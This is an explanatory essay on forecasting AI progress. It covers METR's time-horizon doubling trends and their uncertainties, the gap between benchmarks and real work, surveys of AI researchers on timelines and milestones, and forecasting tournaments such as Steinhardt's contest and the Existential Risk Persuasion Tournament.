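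METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set of tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. For models since 2023 it was 131 days, down from 165 on the old tasks, and for models since 2024 it was 89 days, down from 109. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models themselves had not changed.

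METR updated its chart again on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Some coverage understates how much the doubling time has shortened since 2025. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months, but METR's figure was seven.

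These differences matter a great deal for a forecast. The best model of November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. After 13 months of growth with a doubling time of T months, the horizon would be 5 × 2^(13/T) hours:

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 18 hours |
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours |
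| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 41 hours |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 109 hours |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 61 hours |

The last row uses models from 2026, so nobody could have calculated it at the start of the year. The three rows above it were all available in January, from one organisation and one set of tasks, and the highest is more than five times the lowest. Even within one period, the forecast is uncertain. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which gives forecasts from 27 to 65 hours.

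A working week is about 40 hours, so the trend since 2023 came closest. That may be luck, because the November figure comes from a different set of tasks. At 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon of five hours would reach 40 hours in about eleven months, in October 2026, which is compatible with the 61 hours in the table.

It is hard to know in advance which period a forecaster should use. A long period includes more models but mixes today's pace with that of 2019, when developers trained models differently. A short one reflects current methods but relies on a few models with wide error bars. Knowing why growth sped up can help a forecaster choose. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found faster progress on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Those fields suit reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically. If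 the faster growth came from expanding this kind of training from a small base, it could end once the training takes up much of a developer's computing budget. Growth could also speed up further if AI accelerates AI research, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found was happening at that company.

Some of the speed-up may also come from the time-horizon scale itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. It finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours,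 though both are tenfold increases. METR puts the GPT-4 of November 2023 at 3.6 minutes and the Claude Sonnet 3.7 of February 2025 at an hour, so models moved through this easier range between those dates. This may have made the trends that start in 2023 or 2024 look steeper, but it can't explain the growth from one hour to forty.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because recent growth might be faster than that trend, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

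She withdrew it seven weeks later, explaining in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that METR had since estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Anthropic had released that model only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Taken at face value, METR's estimates for the two models imply a doubling every two months. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result was consistent with anything from almost no progress to a thirteenfold jump.

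Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, and gave more weight to results on individual tasks. METR's set contained 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Given very precise specifications, AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), projects that would take a person weeks or months. With ten months left in the year, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail at half of all 24-hour tasks by the end of it. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, though it might not be possible to measure.

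The result reported in November, a working week, lies between her two forecasts and at the edge of her January range. A well-calibrated forecaster should expect results outside such a range 40% of the time, so the January forecast was too low but not absurd. The March forecast looks too high unless a newer model does much better before the end of the year. Her January median was low mainly because she stayed close to the long-run trend. Two weeks after that forecast, METR published the steeper trend since 2023, which gives about 41 hours.

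### Running out of hard tasks

The interval for Opus 4.6 was wide because METR was running out of tasks that the model could not do. To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once a model completes most of its longest tasks. The estimate then depends on a few results, and the true horizon may be longer than any task in the set.

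Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But it is expensive to build these tasks and to pay experts to spend days on each. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than any in the original set. These let METR keep measuring, but the late-2026 horizon is not quite the same quantity as the 2025 one. Anyone who made a forecast about the old horizon now has to decide whether the new one can be used to score it.

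Cotra doubts that the concept of a time horizon will remain meaningful for much longer. An hour spent debugging a failed test is hard to divide among people, because whoever does it has to keep the whole problem in mind. A month-long software project can be divided among several people, and a project of several years almost always is. She compares such projects to an arithmetic test with a hundred questions, which is a hundred separate tasks of thirty seconds each. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others.

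Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. But it might work for surprisingly many software projects. In that case the line on METR's chart could understate the change, and the difference between a horizon of 100 hours and one of 1,000 would matter less than the difference between one hour and ten. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team of people would need.

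### Will the curve flatten?

In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth in METR's horizons might already be slowing. METR's exponential trend, a straight line on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and his co-authors took the same 15 leading models and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises ever faster up to an inflection point, then slows and levels off. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared, and its squared error was about a twelfth of that for METR's exponential.

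That comparison gives the sigmoid an advantage. The sigmoid has an extra adjustable constant, and it was fitted by minimising errors in the horizon itself, so the few recent models with long horizons largely determined the fit. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a twofold error the same weight whether the horizon is three seconds or three hours. The paper acknowledges that the two fits are not directly comparable, and says it aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of its own.

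Later models had time horizons well above the sigmoid's predictions. A sigmoid reaches its inflection point at half its final height. The best models had horizons of 1.5 to 2 hours in mid-2025, where this curve had its inflection point, so its ceiling must have been about three or four hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was already higher than that, and even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours.

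The paper's second model, which is harder to dismiss, treats a language model's capability as the product of two technologies, the basic model and its training in step-by-step reasoning, each with its own S-curve. When one technology levels off, another may take over, and the product can look exponential until the last one levels off. The fit put the inflection point for basic models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Its forecasts matched METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then fell below it. A horizon of a working week by November is far above both, so this forecast failed too. The reasoning behind it could still be right if the last S-curve comes later. On this view, extending the exponential assumes further breakthroughs, which past horizons can't predict.

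Nor can they show where a ceiling lies. If x is the horizon on an exponential path, a sigmoid with ceiling K that starts out on the same path gives x/(1 + x/K):

| Exponential | Sigmoid, ceiling of 100 hours | Sigmoid, ceiling of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.0 hours |
| 100 hours | 50 hours | 91 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 91 hours | 500 hours |

At five hours the three curves differ by less than 5%. METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, which is too wide to tell the curves apart. Predicting a slowdown therefore requires evidence about its causes, such as the cost of training or a shortage of checkable problems.

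### How long do the tasks take people?

A horizon can be no more accurate than the human times used to calculate it. METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, although a person giving up after ten hours suggests that the task takes longer than that, at least for them. METR combines the times of successful attempts using a geometric mean, which gives two hours for attempts of one hour and four hours. An ordinary average would give two and a half hours, and would raise the times across the whole set by about 25%.

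In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend in November with these uncertainties included. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

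If every task really takes twice as long as METR estimates, time horizons of five and ten hours become ten and twenty, and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time changes only if the percentage error varies with task length, and even then it changes little when measured over a long enough period. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings. If METR had overestimated the longest ones by a factor of two, the true number would be 12 doublings, and a doubling time of seven months would become about seven and a half.

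The recent trend is much more sensitive to errors in the human times. Going from five hours to forty takes three doublings. If the time at the long end were overestimated by the same factor of two, there would be only two doublings, and the doubling time would be 50% longer. The human times for most of the long tasks are only estimates, and the note for METR reports a colleague's warning that this could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler points to another possible bias, which nobody outside METR can test. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest experts, those tasks will look too short, and the true trend is steeper than the chart shows. The seven-month doubling time is therefore well supported as an average since 2019, but the 3.6-month doubling time, on which forecasts for the next few years now depend, is based on the least certain human times.

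### Benchmarks and real work

The writer Ramez Naam objects that the chart measures the wrong kind of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data on tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google gave to AI. For the same models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google.

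For the benchmark side of this comparison, Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, into METR horizons rather than using METR's own measurements. He also used horizons for 80% success instead of the usual 50%. The note for METR calls the 80% horizon something of an afterthought. METR's curve has only two adjustable constants, so better results on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. An error in the conversion or in the shape of the curve would change the ratios.

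The company figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. In another comparison, Naam estimates the leading benchmark horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which he gives as 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. OpenAI's figure is therefore about 12 minutes and Google's about 9.

OpenAI's agents can complete tasks longer than twelve minutes at a lower success rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. That would put their 50% horizon at around two or three hours, which is still short of a working week by a factor of perhaps 10 to 20, rather than 33, if the two figures describe models of similar ability.

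The kind of task also seems to matter at least as much as its length. According to Udinmwen, the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. METR had already found, according to its author's note, that horizons for using a computer by sight (clicking on what appears on a screen) were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

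Naam answers critics who object that the index may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could matter a lot for the 80% horizon. If 15% of the jobs that employees assign cannot be done, because a file is missing or the request makes no sense, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, the agent has no 80% horizon, however capable it is. Real work does include such jobs, though, and someone has to notice them.

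If Naam's factor of 33 is right and stays constant, real work would lag the benchmark trend by about five doublings, which is 18 months at the current pace or three years at the old one. Forecasters could allow for a constant lag. The more serious part of Naam's case is his finding that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. If the gap keeps growing, forecasters cannot use the benchmark trend to predict when anything will happen in the workplace. Four months at one company is too little to establish that the gap will keep growing. Employees may also have given the agents harder jobs as the agents improved, which would hold down the measured growth.

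There is evidence of the gap apart from Naam's calculations. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its own index. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original set.

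METR's researchers acknowledge that its tasks differ from office work. The tasks are well defined and need no knowledge of a company's existing code or of what colleagues have discussed. A computer can also check the results of most of them. Developers can train models on any problem that can be checked this way, so a benchmark built from such problems will tend to overstate how well models do on other work.

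### Tasks that need judgement

For the November update, METR also tested models on tasks where success is harder to check. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks resemble parts of AI research that give slow or unclear feedback, such as choosing what to study next. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, told MIT Technology Review that the results did not surprise him.

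Models are improving at this work too. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A model could presumably clear this bar without being useful to METR. Two verbal grades a year apart are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

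## Predictions and surveys of AI researchers

When there is no trend to extrapolate, people usually ask AI researchers what to expect. Researchers have made predictions about AI since the field began, and their best-known early ones were far too optimistic.

### Dates that passed

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was wrong about AI's capabilities, since machines could do very little of that work in 1985. Other famous predictions failed at least partly because people were slow to adopt the available technology. Forecasters who want to learn from these failures need to distinguish errors about capability from errors about adoption.

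Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) scores this as a miss. By 2021 some programs had matched radiologists at narrow tasks such as finding breast cancer on mammograms, so Hinton was partly right about reading scans, but he was wrong about the profession. Radiologists also advise other doctors, handle unusual cases and take legal responsibility for the result, and hospitals kept hiring them.

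Forecasts about self-driving cars can overestimate both the technology and how quickly it will spread. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla's cars still needed a driver watching the road that year, so he had overestimated the technology. But in October 2020 a rival company, Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona, so a prediction of driverless taxis in one American city by the end of that year would have been correct. Expecting them in most cities within another year or two would still have been a mistake, because each new city takes permits, vehicles, testing and money.

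Only one of the five predictions that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026 came true. The site collects the most prominent public predictions, so these are not a fair sample of what experts think. It also marks a prediction as "missed" whether it was off by six months or sixty years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at the size of the errors and found that leaders of AI companies had recently been only a little too optimistic. A reader who interpreted their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have done quite well.

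### Always twenty years away

*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Simon's prediction of twenty years is in the middle of that range.

If forecasters had been converging on a real date, the predicted wait should have shrunk as time passed. Someone who said "twenty years" in 1970 should have said "ten years" in 1980. Forecasters may favor about twenty years because it is near enough to interest an audience but too far off for anyone to hold them to it.

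The most repeated finding in Armstrong and Sotala's paper, that experts and lay people made very similar predictions, was a mistake. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, pointed out in 2016 that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet, and they agreed. The column recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, but they had taken it to show whether the person was an expert. The 15-to-25-year cluster does not depend on that column. Even if the predictions had been similar, that would not have shown that experts were no more accurate than the public, because many of the predicted dates were still in the future.

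People who publish a date for human-level AI are also an odd group, because most researchers never do. Surveys try to reach the rest.

### Who answered, and what they said

Müller and Bostrom (2016) report an early survey of experts in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave an even chance of such a machine around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

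For the 2016 survey behind Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the researchers wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. Their definition was stricter. Unaided machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the results. A separate team ran a similar survey in 2019, which Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, describe. The last two columns show the year by which the combined forecast reached 50%:

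| Survey | Answers used | Response rate | Machines do every task | Every occupation is automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2019 | 296 | 20% | 2060 (over 90% of tasks) | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The predicted date for "every task" hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 37, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* The predicted date then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI Impacts widened the survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, but researchers from the four new venues held much the same views as the others, so the change in the sample does not explain the shift.

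The 2019 team also wrote again to the people who had answered in 2016, and could match 49 of them to their old answers. The group's expected date had moved from 2062 to 2076 in just over three years, though with so few people this could be chance.

With response rates of 15% to 21%, the results could be biased if people with strong opinions were more likely to reply. AI Impacts tried to limit this by paying respondents and keeping the topic vague in the invitation. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace reports that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were somewhat less likely to reply and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. A perfectly representative sample would therefore probably have made the 2023 survey's forecast date slightly earlier.

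In 2016, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia gave a combined forecast of 30 years, while those with one from North America gave 74 years. Seniority and number of citations made no detectable difference. The two groups went to the same conferences and read the same papers, so it is hard to see how differences in their knowledge about AI could explain the 44-year gap.

### The same question in different words

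The 2023 survey asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to do every job. A job is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job, yet the two forecasts were 69 years apart. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because both questions asked what would be feasible and told respondents to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the survey "full of contradictions".

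AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, chosen at random, so the gap does not mean that any individual gave contradictory answers. Before answering the main occupations question, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated, so they already had a very hard case in mind. Only people who got the tasks question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and her co-authors do not know which of these differences produced the gap.

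For a third forecast, respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If an area had covered a quarter of the distance in six years, the rest would take another 18 years at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years. Asking directly about tasks gave 24 years, and asking about occupations gave 93.

A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. It gave the other half fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the chance by each. Both forms ask about the same beliefs, but for "every task" in 2023, the answers put the 50% chance at 2040 (17 years ahead) when respondents supplied years and at 2057 (34 years ahead) when they supplied probabilities. The published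 figure of 2047 combines the two. Zhang and colleagues also found shorter timelines, by 57%, when people supplied the years. Nobody has established which form gives more accurate forecasts.

The shift towards earlier dates holds despite all this, because even the longer of the two waits in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined wait of 37 years in 2022. So the surveys are better evidence that researchers changed their minds than that any particular year is right.

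Analysts then have to turn the answers into a single forecast. Each respondent supplies only three points, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090, so analysts fit a smooth curve to each set and average the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. For example, the 2016 survey asked when AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller. The original paper gives a median of 33 years, or 2049, while Zhang and colleagues combined the survey's answers by a different method and got 2059.

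An average can also misrepresent the typical researcher's view of unlikely outcomes. The 2023 forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task by 2027, but an average of 10% could result from one respondent in five saying 50% and the rest saying zero.

### Milestones that have come due

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and respondents expected 20 of them within ten years. Those ten years are now up. Many of the milestones are hard to score because their descriptions leave room for argument, but some are clear enough:

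| Milestone | Median forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Start of 2020 | The program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 | Half a year too late |
| Write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 | 3 years too late |
| Write a school history essay that gets high marks | Start of 2026 | GPT-4 got the top mark in a US history exam for school students in 2023 | 3 years too late |
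| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 beat the top human score on the 2024 paper in 2025 | 25 years too late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | Start of 2022 | Robots could not do it by then | Too early |

The 2016 forecasts for poker, programming and essays were reasonably accurate, since AI reached those milestones at most a few years sooner than predicted. The laundry forecast was too early. When AI Impacts surveyed a new sample of researchers in 2023, they still placed that milestone in the future.

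The researchers' worst forecasts were about mathematics. They expected AI to take 34 years to reach the Putnam milestone, but it took between nine and ten. A 34-year forecast has more room to be too late than a shorter one, but this one was also worse in proportion than the essay forecast, which was nearly ten years when the actual time was about seven. They expected AI to take 43 years, until about 2059, to routinely prove theorems fit for top journals and to choose those theorems itself. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. This met at least the proving part of the milestone 33 years early, though people had mostly chosen the problems.

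Researchers did not steadily correct these errors as the dates approached. AI Impacts compared 18 milestones from the 2016 survey with its 2022 and 2023 waves, and the predicted dates for 15 of them had moved later. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted dates for 21 of 32 milestones moved earlier, but the average shift was only one year, compared with 13 years for "every task" in the same surveys.

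### The Millennium Prize problems

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a survey that AI Impacts ran at the end of 2024. AI Impacts asked when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem like the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems, and according to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. In 2000 the institute named seven unsolved problems as the most important in mathematics and offered a million dollars for each. Mathematicians had solved one by 2024.

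In September 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved with AI. The researchers had expected a wait of about 29 years, but it lasted 21 months. The question mentioned the Millennium problems only as an example, so an earlier result on another famous problem might already have met the condition, which would make the error slightly larger.

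A median date gives little indication of how surprised the forecaster should be by an early success. If the chance of a solution were the same every year, a 50% chance within 29 years would mean about 2.4% a year, or 4% over the first 21 months. Most respondents presumably expected the chance to grow as AI improved, so their estimate for those months would have been below 4%.

The same conversion allows the survey to be compared with other groups' forecasts, which cover different periods. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked a selected panel of experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The median was 60%, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and another quarter below 30%. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%. *The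 AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters put the chance of a solution that year at 5%.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Chance per year, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 | 2% |
| Todd | 7% by December 2027 | 3% |
| Expert panel, 2025 | 60% by 2040 | 6% |
| Best human and AI forecasters, summer 2026 | 5% by the end of 2026 | 10% |

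The survey's forecast was the least accurate, but it was also the earliest and had the least evidence behind it. The panel's 60% is less impressive than it looks beside the forecast of 2054, because it covers a 15-year period and counts merely helping with a solution as success. Every group in the table thought a solution unlikely in the two years that mattered, and the last group made its forecast within months of the event.

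One success that forecasters had given a 5% chance could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for two Millennium problems solved in three months. The two solutions are not independent evidence, since one advance in AI could easily lead to both. But AI also solved hundreds of other open problems, which a lucky break on one problem would not explain. The forecasters had misjudged how good AI was becoming at mathematics in general.

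Todd says he was wrong because he did not expect AI to master difficult problems with known answers so quickly, and because he thought there might be a wide gap between doing that and having a new idea. Many mathematicians would probably have said the same. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, correctly predicted the result in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, called that forecast "pure fantasy". With so many people making public predictions, somebody was likely to get this one right, so Schmidt's success on its own is weak evidence of skill. Some of the survey's respondents very likely gave early dates too, but the median does not show them.

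### Opinions that nobody scores

AI Impacts pays respondents about $50 each, whether or not their forecasts come true. The survey takes about 15 minutes and covers many subjects besides dates, so a researcher who has never thought about when AI will solve a Millennium problem has perhaps a minute to come up with three numbers. Unsurprisingly, the answers depend on the wording. Grace herself writes that the forecasts "should be treated as rough estimates".

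Survey results are also slow to appear. At the end of October 2025, AI Impacts still described the results of the December 2024 survey as "coming soon". In April 2026, the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* therefore used 2047 as the latest estimate from a large survey, although the answers behind it were two and a half years old. By then, the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power were in the 2030s.

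A survey of conference authors will mostly record the academic view. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in academia. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the companies building the most advanced systems. Company staff see new models first, but they also have an interest in believing in them. Twenty-five interviews cannot settle whether the early access or the interest matters more.

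The surveys measure researchers' opinions well. In every wave AI Impacts has published, the median respondent put at least a 5% chance on an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the 2023 figure was the same among those who had given the subject little or no thought. This refutes the claim, repeated for years, that nobody who worked in AI took the risk of extinction seriously, though the true risk could still be far above or below 5%. Repeating the same questions also shows when opinions change, as they did after ChatGPT was released.

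Surveys could be more useful if they scored individual researchers. The 2016 paper suggested using the milestones due within ten years to identify the better forecasters, whose predictions could then count for more on the questions still open. This requires surveying the same people again, and the 2019 team ended up with 49 of them when it tried.

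## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

In a forecasting tournament, participants answer questions with fixed dates and the organisers score every answer. Tournaments about AI have often included both superforecasters and AI experts, so they also test whether skill at forecasting politics and economics carries over to AI.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reviews a contest that Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started in August 2021. He commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions.

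The forecasters' largest error was on MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests. The best system scored about 7% in 2021, and they predicted 12.7% by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, they predicted 57.1%, and the best system reached 67.5%. Progress was slightly faster than they expected on a video recognition test and slower on a test with images altered to fool the model.

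Much of the MATH error came from the timing of the deadline. Google published the 50.3% result, from its model Minerva, on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

For the second year, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts, as did users of Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, which fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU fell at his 66th percentile, so neither result should have surprised him much. Hypermind's forecasters again did badly on MMLU. Their median forecast was at one point 72.5%, even though Steinhardt estimated that a developer could reach 74.2% just by combining the strengths of two existing models.

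Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus users first and himself a close second, followed by AI experts, superforecasters and finally Hypermind. The experts and superforecasters had forecast 2024, not 2023, in a separate tournament, so he had no results to score them on. He instead judged them by how far they were from the 2024 forecasts that Metaculus users, the group he ranked first, made a year later. The whole ranking is based on two benchmarks.

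*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes from the contest that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year. The evidence is thin, because in the first year Steinhardt had only hallway conversations with colleagues. His own guess is that experts do better when they have to write down numbers and can win a little money.

Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had found it easy to imagine a gain of 14 points on MATH from a list of possible improvements, and the actual gain was about 18. Most of the improvements on his list happened, but he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more text.

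In a comment on the review, one Hypermind participant said they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for many months before the public did.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a much broader contest. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer.

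Four of the results were AI advances that most participants had thought unlikely. The table gives the probabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The last two columns convert them into Brier scores, treating each result as a yes-or-no question.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Brier score, superforecasters | Brier score, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
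| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

The experts thought the gold medal almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but their Brier score of (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84, was not much better than the superforecasters' 0.95. Both groups had been confident that the medal would not be won, and both would have scored below 0.01 if they had been right. One result is weak evidence, but over all four results the experts' average score was more than twice as bad as the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would score each time, and the superforecasters' was more than three times as bad.

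Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. For example, the experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

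Superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". One reason is that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Until somebody uses a nuclear weapon, a rule that gives its use no chance gets a perfect score every year, while a careful forecaster who gives it 2% scores slightly worse. Another reason is that other questions were about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts raised accuracy considerably. There is weak evidence that these medians beat "no change", but they did not beat "the trend continues".

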